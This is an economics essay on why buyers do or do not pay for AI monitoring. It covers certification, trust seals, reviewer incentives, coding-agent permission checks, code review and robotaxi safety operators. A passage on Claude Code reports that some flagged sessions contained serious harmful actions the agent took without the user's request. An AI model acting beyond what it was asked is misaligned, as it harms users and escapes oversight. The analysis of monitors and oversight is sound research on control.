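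If the certifier publishes exact results, its most profitable fee is $1,500. Sellers whose monitoring is worth more than $3,000 pay it, and buyers value the other sellers' monitoring at its average of $1,500. The certifier earns $75,000. If it instead gives an identical certificate to every seller that pays, buyers value certified monitoring at the market average of $3,000 and assume that monitoring without a certificate is worthless. All 100 sellers then pay a fee of just under $3,000, and the certifier earns almost $300,000, although buyers learn nothing about a seller's monitoring from the certificate.

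In Lizzeri's model, when some products are worse than useless, the certifier rejects those and reveals nothing else about the rest, so buyers learn only that a certified product met a minimum standard. In the same model, competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Several firms audit companies under ISO/IEC 42001, but a certificate that shows only a pass gives buyers no way to compare the companies that hold it.

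### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

Partial information can still be useful to buyers. Erlei and colleagues tested this with 330 people recruited online. Each person made 30 decisions: ten on whether a picture of skin showed signs of cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents, for each correct answer.

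Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group, and the researchers did not announce the number. They replaced all ten systems after every round, so nobody could find one good system and keep using it.

Three of the six main groups, each with 50 members, saw only the systems' names. The other three also saw an accuracy score for each system (partial disclosure). A low score always meant a bad system, but a third of the bad systems had high scores, like products that do well on a benchmark and badly in use. Another 30 people, who faced nine bad systems and one good one, received full disclosure. They also saw a score for the quality of each system's training data, which let them identify the good system with certainty.

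The table shows the experiment's settings and its main result. Earlier studies suggested that people working alone would be correct about 55% of the time.

| Bad systems out of ten | Accuracy of a system picked at random | Accuracy of a system picked from those with high scores | Extra coins per ten decisions for people who saw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 |
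| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

Thirty-six coins is slightly more than one extra correct answer in ten. The gain came entirely from better choices of system. Erlei and colleagues estimate that seeing the scores reduced the odds that a person who delegated would pick a bad system by about 91% when three were bad, 60% when six were bad and 55% when nine were bad. Seeing the scores did not significantly change how often people delegated. People who saw them did about as well with six bad systems as with three.

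People who saw only names learned little, although they found out after each decision whether the answer was right. They delegated too rarely when most systems were good and too often when most were bad, and their guesses about the number of bad systems barely improved.

Full disclosure raised earnings by about 91 coins per ten decisions compared with no disclosure in the same market. Even so, participants delegated only about 58% of their decisions to a system they could see was right 90% of the time. This cost them 147 coins on average, or roughly 20% of what they would have earned by delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI may explain this, but the experiment does not distinguish among these explanations.

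By analogy, a good label for monitoring might move customers from bad suppliers to good ones without making more customers want monitoring. That would help an honest seller that is losing business to one that only pretends to monitor, but it would not help much if most customers prefer to buy no monitoring at all.

The experiment does not test willingness to pay, because nobody had to pay for monitoring or for the scores. Participants who delegated a question gave up only the chance to answer it themselves. The scores were always truthful, and the simulated sellers could not change their prices, cheat or leave, so Akerlof's spiral could not begin. The AI systems were also experience goods, because participants got immediate feedback. Buyers of monitoring wait much longer for weaker evidence, so they would probably find it even harder to learn which suppliers are good. But a company choosing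 a supplier can demand documents and hire experts, which a person earning ten cents per answer would not do.

### Stopping at the purchasing requirement

Sellers also decide how much to let buyers see. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Florian Burnat and Brittany Davidson model a developer that sells to one deployer in three stages:

1. The developer chooses how auditable its product will be, for example through documents and test access, and how much real mitigation to carry out. Mitigation makes harm less likely.
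2. The deployer buys if auditability meets a fixed purchasing requirement. It then builds the product into its business, which makes switching costly, and decides how much to monitor.
3. If harm occurs, a regulator can penalise the developer when there is usable evidence. Both auditability and monitoring make such evidence more likely.

After a sale, the developer's expected penalty is

*F* × *h* × (*v* + *A*),

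where *F* is the size of the penalty, *h* is the chance of harm, *v* is the chance that auditability and the deployer's monitoring produce evidence, and *A* is the extra exposure created by an independent audit.

A developer that falls short of the purchasing requirement loses the sale. One that exceeds it wins no additional sales, spends more, and increases *v*, which makes any harm more likely to end in a penalty. The deployer monitors slightly less when the product is more auditable, but not enough to offset this increase. The developer therefore meets the requirement exactly.

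The developer decides how much to spend on mitigation differently. Mitigation reduces *h*, and the developer adds more until the next improvement would cost as much as the penalty it avoids. If harm seldom leaves evidence, the penalty is small, so the developer does little mitigation. Burnat and Davidson call it "proxy compliance" when the developer meets the visible requirement but does less real mitigation than would be best for society.

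Switching costs make this worse, because a deployer that cannot credibly threaten to leave has less reason to monitor, and the developer can then mitigate less. Adapting software, prompts and training data to one AI model locks a deployer in this way. In the formal model, the value of the deployer's recourse is divided by one plus the switching cost, so half remains when the switching cost is 1 and a tenth when it is 9.

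In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm without any mitigation is 0.60, and the purchasing requirement is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Deployer's monitoring | Developer's mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High switching costs, no independent audit | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Lower switching costs, no independent audit | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Lower switching costs and an independent audit | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

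The developer's auditability is 0.2 in every row, so a buyer comparing the paperwork would see three equally good products. Lower switching costs remove about 27% of the expected harm, and the independent audit removes the rest. In this example, an audit exposure of about 0.42 would be enough to remove all the expected harm, whatever the switching cost. The third row assumes an exposure of 1, and the deployer stops monitoring there because no harm is left for it to find.

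These numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate how much real audits would achieve. The audit in the third row has independent access and leads to penalties, while a ceremonial audit would add almost nothing to *A*. The model also covers one developer making one sale, so it omits the incentive that reputation depends on, the risk of losing future profits if customers discover a fault.

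The deployer in the model can observe the developer's mitigation, so it isn't deceived, but its purchasing rule ignores mitigation. This suggests that buyers could remedy the problem themselves by adopting a stricter rule. Under the same formulas, raising the requirement from 0.2 to about 0.92 would also reduce harm to zero, as long as the sale was valuable enough for the developer to comply. But this remedy relies on the regulator's existing penalties, and on auditability that produces evidence when something goes wrong. A requirement that developers can satisfy with well-written policies would give them much less reason to reduce harm.

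Burnat and Davidson propose ways to test the model. Researchers could compare developers' reported performance with independent measurements before and after outsiders gain better access. They could also study whether deployers monitor more after switching becomes easier. If the model is right, harm should increase when switching becomes harder, even while the documents remain just as good.

### Website trust seals

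Privacy seals on websites give a longer record of what can happen when buyers see a certificate but not the conduct behind it. The best-known issuer was TRUSTe, whose seal appeared on sites such as eBay. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each site's registration form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the software that sites offered and looked for spyware. Edelman was on the company's advisory board.

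Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to carry the seal. A seal like this should make an informed buyer slightly more suspicious. The link between the seal and failure persisted when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms.

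TRUSTe relied heavily on applicants' own descriptions of their practices. Some of its rules repeated existing obligations, such as the federal requirement to let people unsubscribe from commercial emails. Edelman reports that TRUSTe revoked only two certifications in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe's seal was probably more informative at first. Of the 61 sites it certified in July 1998, none later failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 sites it certified in January 2006. Edelman could not observe how the earlier sites behaved in 1998, so he used their later behaviour instead. The pattern fits his explanation that careful companies gave the seal a good reputation, and less careful ones then joined to benefit from it before customers noticed.

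TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusions of an early version of the study. It called its process rigorous and said that about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. TRUSTe's standard also covered different things from SiteAdvisor's tests. It concerned privacy and informed choice and did not limit how many emails a site could send to people who registered, so a site could meet the standard and still fail the tests. Customers who took the seal as proof of general honesty misunderstood its scope. A buyer would make the same mistake by taking a certificate for an AI management system as proof that a chatbot works.

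The US Federal Trade Commission later supported part of this criticism in an official complaint. It alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual recertifications between 2006 and January 2013, while telling the public on its website that certified companies were recertified every year. During that period, customers saw the same seal whether or not anyone had repeated the check. In November 2014, the FTC announced that TRUSTe had agreed to pay $200,000 and stop misrepresenting its process. It approved the final order the following March (FTC, 2015).

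BBBOnLine, a stricter seal, performed better. The Better Business Bureau ran it and required applicants to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of the 287 sites with its privacy seal failed SiteAdvisor's tests, about 1%, although the sample is too small to show that they were safer than other sites. But BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals and had a backlog of applications, and it later stopped accepting new applicants. Edelman thinks this was probably because so few sites participated. The more careful certifier left the market while the less careful one continued, as in Akerlof's account.

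Worthless seals should disappear once customers learn to ignore them, but this can take years if customers learn slowly or never check. Meanwhile, a seal can be profitable, and a website can test this by showing the seal to a random half of its visitors and measuring whether more of them register. Edelman also cites research on price-comparison sites, where merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. Customers were evidently willing to pay for a sign of safety, but this does not ensure that anyone performs the checks. A seller's decision to renew a certificate shows only that the certificate brings in business.

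### A disputed case in 2026

Business buyers use certificates much as consumers use seals. Many ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the supplier's controls over security, availability, privacy and similar areas. According to the US business magazine Inc., such a report can decide whether a supplier wins a large contract. Delve, a startup founded in 2023, promised to use AI agents to get companies through this process in days instead of weeks or months. It told Inc. in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers.

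A whistleblower has since alleged that Delve produced fraudulent audit reports and fabricated evidence of controls for hundreds of customers. *The Delve Scandal*, a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, notes that Delve disputes aspects of the allegations. They remain unproven, so the case does not show that anyone issued certificates without real testing. The commentary suggests that such practices are probably not the norm but acknowledges that nobody can tell how widespread they are.

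Mondaq's criticism of buyers does not depend on whether the allegations are true. Purchasing teams may value a quick certificate over a thorough one, accept a report without checking which systems it covers, or treat it as proof that the supplier is secure today. Mondaq advises them to ask when the testing took place, what has changed since and how independent the auditor was. It also suggests being curious about a set of reports in which dozens of companies had no incidents. These questions take little effort to ask and would apply equally well to a report on an AI agent.

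SOC 2 work is growing quickly, and the American Institute of CPAs has advised peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, to look for the risks that come with higher volumes, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The AI certification market is smaller and less experienced, so its reviewers have fewer past engagements to compare a suspicious report with.

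### Restaurant hygiene grades

Labels have worked better in some other markets. Erlei and colleagues cite evidence that prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and moved customers towards those with higher grades. In the best-known study, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that after Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998, inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

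The last of these findings has not held up. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined it in 2019 with better data and found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading began. Hospital admissions then also fell in neighbouring counties, which had not changed their grading. The grades may still have changed how restaurants and diners behaved, but the case is weaker evidence that labels prevent harm than people often assume.

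AI monitoring shares some features that make hygiene grades practical. A deployer cannot see most of a developer's checks before signing a contract, just as customers cannot see into a restaurant's kitchen before ordering. In both markets, an inspector can arrive without warning. Testing an AI system can cost less than visiting a kitchen, since software can send thousands of difficult requests and count the failures. The quarterly tests under AIUC-1 are a step toward this kind of inspection. An inspector could also turn the results into a simple grade, like the single accuracy score that helped people in Erlei and colleagues' experiment.

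AI monitoring lacks other features of restaurant grading. County inspectors visit every restaurant, and the restaurant does not choose them, whereas an AI company usually selects its own auditor and decides which products to submit. A diner who sees a C in the window can walk to the restaurant next door, but a deployer may need months to switch models, so a bad grade would have less effect on its supplier's sales. Inspectors know how warm a refrigerator has to be before food becomes dangerous, while nobody has comparable knowledge of how many failures a particular AI control prevents.

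A poorly designed grade could also encourage the wrong behaviour. Public report cards for health care led some providers to avoid patients who might lower their scores. Similarly, if customers judged an AI company by its number of incidents, the company could refuse difficult uses or define incidents narrowly without improving its monitoring.

Experience with food labels suggests that it matters whether disclosure is compulsory. According to Erlei and colleagues, sellers of healthier products tend to publish nutritional information voluntarily, while sellers of less healthy ones often do not. Compulsory labels change what people buy by revealing the bad results too. Most AI certificates are voluntary, so a buyer who sees no certificate cannot tell whether the supplier failed the audit, never applied for one or decided that its customers would not care.

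## Whether buyers keep paying once failures are rare

A buyer who can recognise good monitoring may still stop paying for it when failures become rare. In case 1 of the break-even table, monitoring cost $4,000 a year and paid for itself as long as the yearly chance of an unmonitored failure stayed above about 1.3%. That buyer might cancel because the risk has fallen, because they underestimate it, or because checking has become more expensive.

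| Change in case 1 | Worth of monitoring to the buyer | Does cancelling waste anything? |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of failure falls from 2% to 0.5% | $1,500 | No, monitoring now costs more than it saves everyone together |
| The chance stays at 2%, but the buyer believes it is 1% | $6,000, though the buyer thinks it is $3,000 | Yes |
| The price of monitoring rises from $4,000 to $12,000 | $6,000 | No, unless a cheaper check would work as well |

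The mistake in the second row is easy to make. Monitoring prevents half of all failures in this example, so a buyer who has always paid for it sees a failure rate of 1% a year and may assume the rate would be the same without it. If the buyer cancels, the rate rises to 2%, but the next failure is still fifty years away on average. A company that runs a hundred such systems would see failures rise from about one a year to two, and would have a fair chance of noticing within several years. Large deployers can therefore learn from experience what monitoring is worth, but small ones mostly cannot. A record of the actions the monitor blocked helps both, because they can examine those actions rather than rely on an absence of accidents.

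Employees misjudge AI systems too. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misperceive an AI's capability and set their effort accordingly, which determines whether a better AI improves their joint results.

A more reliable system does not always reduce the buyer's total risk. If the error rate per task falls tenfold but the buyer assigns ten times as many tasks, it can expect as many errors as before. Buyers also hand over longer tasks. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, as summarised in jc-aiwiki, a collection of notes on AI research, the very longest sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. If the stakes grow as failures become rarer, monitoring may be worth as much as before.

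### The human-AI contracting paradox

Human attention can become more expensive as errors become rarer, even if wages stay the same. Suppose that checking an AI's answer takes $2 worth of a reviewer's effort, that a careful reviewer catches every error, and that the employer pays only for errors caught. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the reviewer finds one error in every 20 cases and must be paid $40 per error to cover that effort. If the AI is wrong in 0.1% of cases, the reviewer finds one in every 1,000 and must be paid $2,000 per error.

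The employer in this example still pays an average of $2 a case, because it pays the larger bounty less often. But the reviewer might work for weeks without earning anything, and somebody would have to confirm each catch.

If the employer pays for correct final answers instead, its total cost rises as errors become rarer. A reviewer who receives *R* for each correct answer earns *R* per case by checking every case, and an average of *R* × (1 − *u*) by passing on the AI's answers unread, where *u* is the AI's error rate. Checking a case takes $2 of effort, so it is worthwhile only if *R* × *u* is at least $2. *R* must therefore be at least $40 at a 5% error rate and $2,000 at 0.1%, and the employer pays it for every case. The reviewer receives almost all of this money for answers the AI got right.

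Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, named this problem in their 2025 paper *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, restate it in a more general form. Their reviewer sees the AI's answer first and decides how much effort to spend on it. The employer cannot observe that effort. If the reviewer corrects a fraction *f* of the AI's errors, the final answer is right with probability

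1 − *u* × (1 − *f*).

More effort raises *f*, but this changes the outcome only when the AI is wrong. If the reviewer cares about average pay and the payment rises linearly with the number of correct answers, the employer must pay at least *K*/*u* per case to sustain a given level of effort, where *K* depends on that level.

Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay grows without limit as errors become rarer under any rule based only on the accuracy of the final answers, including random spot checks, bonuses for high overall accuracy and comparisons between reviewers. However, the minimum they derive for these rules rises more slowly than *K*/*u*. For a reviewer who cares only about average pay, it is proportional to the logarithm of 1/*u*, so it slightly more than doubles when the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, while *K*/*u* rises fiftyfold. Since this is only a lower bound, real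 schemes may cost much more.

The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that the employer cannot see how much effort reviewers make, so the problem is smaller where it can watch them work. The second is that reviewers care only about money and effort, though many doctors and engineers would check carefully out of professional pride. The third is that the employer cannot fine reviewers. A $2,000 fine for each missed error would motivate a reviewer at an average cost of about $2 a case, but few people would accept a job on those terms.

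*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in finance. In the paper, better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker responsible for part of it does nothing, so the employer has to pay that worker more to make honest effort the better choice.

Keeping reviewers competent may also cost more as failures become rarer. *The Institutional Window* (2026) calculates the share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep the skill they would need if the AI failed. If they learn only from the AI's errors, and learn as fast as they forget, the paper's formula implies a share of about 95% when the AI errs in 5% of cases and 99.9% when it errs in 0.1%. For radiology, the paper puts the share at more than 90%, which would cancel most of the time saved by using AI. The share is much lower if people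 also learn by actively checking correct answers. If they learned as much from those as from errors, it would be 50% at any error rate.

### How firms respond

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a partly AI-generated summary for managers, lists three choices a rational firm might make. It might limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

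Relying on the AI alone can be wasteful even if the firm bears every loss itself. At an error rate of 0.1%, a check that costs the reviewer $2 of effort per case is worthwhile if an average error causes more than $2,000 of damage. But a firm that has to pay $2,000 for each correct answer will buy the check only if an average error costs it more than $2 million. If the average error costs an amount between those two figures, the firm skips a worthwhile check. This waste occurs because attention is hard to reward, so making the firm liable for harm to outsiders would not remove it.

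The counterintuitive choice of a less reliable AI has some support. In a 2020 model by Susan Athey and colleagues, which Catalini and colleagues summarise, an organisation may gain by investing less in its AI's reliability when it needs people to keep gathering their own information. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* gives drivers who stop checking their mirrors as an example of what such an organisation wants to avoid.

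In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Those who worked with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those who had low-quality AI or none, according to the management scholar Ethan Mollick, quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). Dell'Acqua's paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, reports that recruiters with low-quality AI learned to work with it better, and that this effect came mainly from the more experienced ones. Inexperienced reviewers might therefore gain little from a worse AI. The experiment is also weak evidence about systems that err once in a thousand cases, since someone who judges 44 applications would probably never meet an error that rare.

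### Ways to keep reviewers attentive

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant wrong AI answers in a known fraction of the reviewer's cases and pay a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. In the earlier example, one planted error in every 20 cases and a $40 bonus would make checking worth $2 a case to the reviewer. The employer would still pay about $2 a case, plus the cost of preparing the errors, whether the AI's own error rate was 5% or 0.1%.

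Ordinary spot checks do not have this effect, because the AI has already answered most of the checked cases correctly, so a reviewer who accepts its answers without looking passes most checks. The planted errors also have to look natural, or reviewers will learn to recognise them and ignore everything else. An employer can create them by altering correct answers or reusing the AI's past mistakes. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on survey and protein data and estimated that it would cut the cost of reaching a given statistical precision by 70–80%. They included savings from choosing which items to label and assumed that reviewers respond to pay exactly as the model predicts.

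Planted errors show whether reviewers catch errors, even in a year when the AI makes no real ones. A deployer can test an automated monitor in the same way by planting forbidden requests.

The Wharton summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose a system makes ten errors in 10,000 cases. If the errors could be anywhere, the firm must pay the reviewer $2,000 for each correct answer, or $20 million in total. If the firm can identify in advance 500 cases that contain all ten errors, the error rate among those cases is 2%, and the firm needs to pay only $100 for each correct answer, or $50,000 in total. The summary also advises managers to reward oversight explicitly and to let people decide when to trust the AI instead of asking them to check everything.

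### Coding agents and user approval

Coding agents show how users treat oversight that takes up their time. Claude Code originally asked users by default to approve each action. According to jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that users gradually came to trust the agent, but adds that some may have been setting the product up as they preferred.

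Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. This takes less time, but it works only if the user notices a harmful action before the agent completes it.

Approval in advance may not have protected users much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they were more attentive when there was something substantial to judge. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automated check stopped 89% of them. Testers stopped about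 17% early in a session but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

This decline fits the contracting paradox if each harmless request made the next check seem less worthwhile, but fatigue could also explain it. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have been more careless than people are with their own code. Anthropic, which sells the product, designed the study.

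In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default on several plans and stopped charging users on those plans for the few extra tokens it uses. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. But users chose their own settings, and another AI model graded the harm, so the difference may not be entirely due to the check.

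For routine commands, the replacement looks efficient because it requires less of the user and appears to catch more. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Some users had removed the checks without replacing them. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests. Skipping the checks is probably sensible in a disposable copy of a project, where mistakes are easy to undo, and reckless when the agent has access to a company's only database. Anthropic's figures do not show how many sessions were of each kind. An employee who bypasses the checks saves their own time while the employer bears most of the possible loss, so *s* is low for the person who decides.

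Gusto, a payroll software company, restored some oversight by adopting an automated check rather than bringing back human ones. Constant requests for permission had been pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May have included a blocked action, so Gusto regularly sees what the automated check does. This example comes from Anthropic's own marketing.

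### Human review of AI-written code

Companies also review code before they use it. A programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this process at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output per engineer. The study covers 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

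Output per active programmer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold because the workforce had also expanded, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 pull requests:

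| Pull requests | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| With some human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |
| With automated AI review | 19 | 260 |

The company did more human review than before, but the number of changes that no colleague looked at still grew about ninefold. This fits a shortage of reviewers' attention better than a belief that the code had become safe, since pull requests labelled as AI-written were no less likely than others to receive human review.

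The company paid for both kinds of review. He and his colleagues do not estimate the cost of the reviewers' time, but they report that monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per programmer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Most of that presumably went to writing code. As the volume of code grew, the company turned to review bots and began to approve some changes automatically.

The share of pull requests that merged stayed almost flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain.

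The merge and reversal rates cannot show whether the cut in human review saved the company money or let faults accumulate that will cost more later. Suppose reading a pull request takes 20 minutes of an engineer's time and costs $33. Human review would then cover its cost if it prevented one $33,000 incident in every 1,000 pull requests. A change that small would not show up in either rate.

The pattern extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in public repositories for AI research. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of code, whether or not it showed signs of AI use. The paper suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, though comments per line can also fall because changes have become longer.

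However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than those written by people. A study by He and colleagues likewise found about 9% more human comments on AI-written changes than on comparable ones. Reviewers may therefore examine AI-written code more closely than other code while having less time for all of it.

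### Safety operators in robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have removed a more visible form of oversight, the employee who sits in the car and takes over if it makes a mistake. Tesla launched its Austin service in June 2025 with supervisors in the front seats. It began carrying passengers without them on 22 January 2026, at first in "a few" cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). The Next Web's *Tesla's Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* reports that a volunteer project later logged 170 Tesla rides in Austin over two weeks and found no supervisor in any of them.

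The company has to cover these operators' pay through fares. Remote staff are much cheaper, because one person can serve many cars. Waymo says in *Advice, Not Control* (2026) that it has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which provide more than 400,000 rides a week. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, those assistants cost about 74 cents per ride, while an operator in each of the 3,000 cars around the clock would cost about $31. The real difference would be smaller because not every car is on the road all the time, but few passengers would choose to pay it if they thought the car was safe without an operator.

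Remote assistance is a different service. Waymo's remote assistants advise the car but do not drive it. Tesla's remote operators sometimes drive. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that at least two Tesla cars crashed while remote operators were driving them, both with a safety monitor behind the wheel. In one of these crashes, the operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence.

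Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven companies about remote assistance and found that their safety practices varied widely and that the companies disclosed little about them. The office argues that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs much stricter remote safeguards than one with a human backup. Passengers who pay for a driverless ride have little way to judge whether those safeguards are in place.

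Tesla's early crash record does not measure the effect of removing the supervisors, because passenger rides without them began only after the period it covers. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January, about one every 57,000 miles, whereas Tesla says its average American customer has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. These figures suggest that the cars still needed close oversight and that supervisors on board did not prevent every crash. Notebookcheck cautions against linking a rise in incidents to the removal of supervisors, because the fleet was growing at the same time.

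Waymo, which has far more experience, claims 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than average human drivers over 127 million driverless miles, according to a separate report in Fortune (2026). If that is right, the remaining risk may be too small to justify an operator in every car. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative says in the same report that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver.

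Deaths are harder to assess than injuries. US roads have a little more than one death for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause, on average, one or two deaths over Waymo's 127 million miles and about 0.01 over Tesla's 800,000. Even a spotless record at Tesla would have been almost no evidence about its risk of fatal crashes. A single software fault might also affect thousands of cars at once, and mileage without such an event is weak evidence about how likely it is. Waymo's decision looks defensible for ordinary crashes, but nobody can yet say whether either company's removal of operators was efficient once rare disasters are counted.

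### Automated checks and rare errors

A company can reduce human review without reducing monitoring. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84% while human review declined. Software can also keep catching errors when they are rare. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session had lasted.

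Automated checks could cost much less than asking users to approve each command. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and each approval request takes ten cents' worth of a user's time. If users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, each one stopped would cost about $7,400 in users' time. An automated check that costs a tenth of a cent per command and stops 89% of dangerous commands would cost about $11 for each one stopped. The check would still be cheaper if its price were a hundred times higher.

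Automated checks can also make human review affordable again. Suppose an AI errs in 0.1% of cases, and a monitor flags 89% of the errors along with 1% of the correct answers. About one flagged case in twelve is a real error. A reviewer who reads only flagged cases, and is paid only for correct final answers, needs about $24 per case instead of $2,000. Since the monitor flags only about 1% of all cases, the employer pays around 27 cents for human review per answer the AI produces. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* proposes a related approach for buyers of AI services. Human inspection and the best AI judges are accurate but expensive, so the proposed contracts adjust how much of this checking the buyer pays for.

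The remaining 11% of errors in this example never reach the reviewer. They may also be the hardest to find if the monitor shares the AI's blind spots, as Catalini and colleagues warned. A firm can look for them by having people read a random sample of the cases the monitor did not flag. If a careful reviewer reads 3,000 such cases and finds no errors, the firm can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contains an error. At $2 per case, this costs $6,000. To be equally confident that fewer than one in 100,000 contains an error, the firm would need the reviewer to read 300,000 cases and find no errors, which would cost $600,000.

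## Whether customers pay to protect people who are not customers

A company that spends $600,000 looking for errors this rare gets its money back only if they would have cost the company itself at least that much. Some of the worst errors would cost it very little, because strangers would bear most of the losses. The break-even rule accounts for this with *s*, the buyer's share of the loss, which varies greatly with the kind of harm.

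### Who bears the harm

| Who bears the harm | Example | What brings the loss back to the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer | A chatbot promises a refund that the shop does not owe | The shop pays the refund |
| The deployer's customers | An assistant gives a shopper bad advice | Complaints and lost business, if the shopper notices |
| Identifiable outsiders | An agent breaks into another company's computers | A claim for damages or bad publicity, if the victim finds out who was responsible |
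| Everyone | A shared failure disrupts much of the economy | The deployer's own small part of the loss |

Hanson's argument that sellers and their customers suffer most of the harm fits the first two rows. A shop that pays a wrong refund bears the whole loss, so *s* is 1. Bad advice hurts shoppers first, and the shop loses money only if they blame it and go elsewhere.

In the third row, the deployer may lose nothing, and what the customer wants can conflict with what the victim needs. Someone who uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of a former partner wants less monitoring, so their willingness to pay for it is negative, however much it is worth to the victim. A supplier that blocks the request may lose a paying customer.

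In the last row, the deployer is one of the victims but still has little reason to act. Suppose 10,000 firms use similar agents, and a shared failure would cost each firm $1 million, or $10 billion in total. If one firm's monitoring lowers the yearly chance of that failure by one in a million, the monitoring is worth $10,000 a year to all the firms together but only $1 to the firm that buys it. At $4,000 a year, every firm would gain if they all bought monitoring, but none would buy it alone.

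Private companies have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to the report.

Each of these features lowers *s*. If a faulty pricing agent overcharges a million people by $5 each, the total harm is $5 million, but few of them will spend an hour complaining about $5. Delay matters because firms discount future losses. At an interest rate of 10%, a $1 million loss in 20 years costs a firm about $149,000 today. If victims can trace only one such loss in five to the firm, its expected cost falls to about $30,000. Society often discounts future losses at a lower rate. At 3%, the same harm would count as about $554,000.

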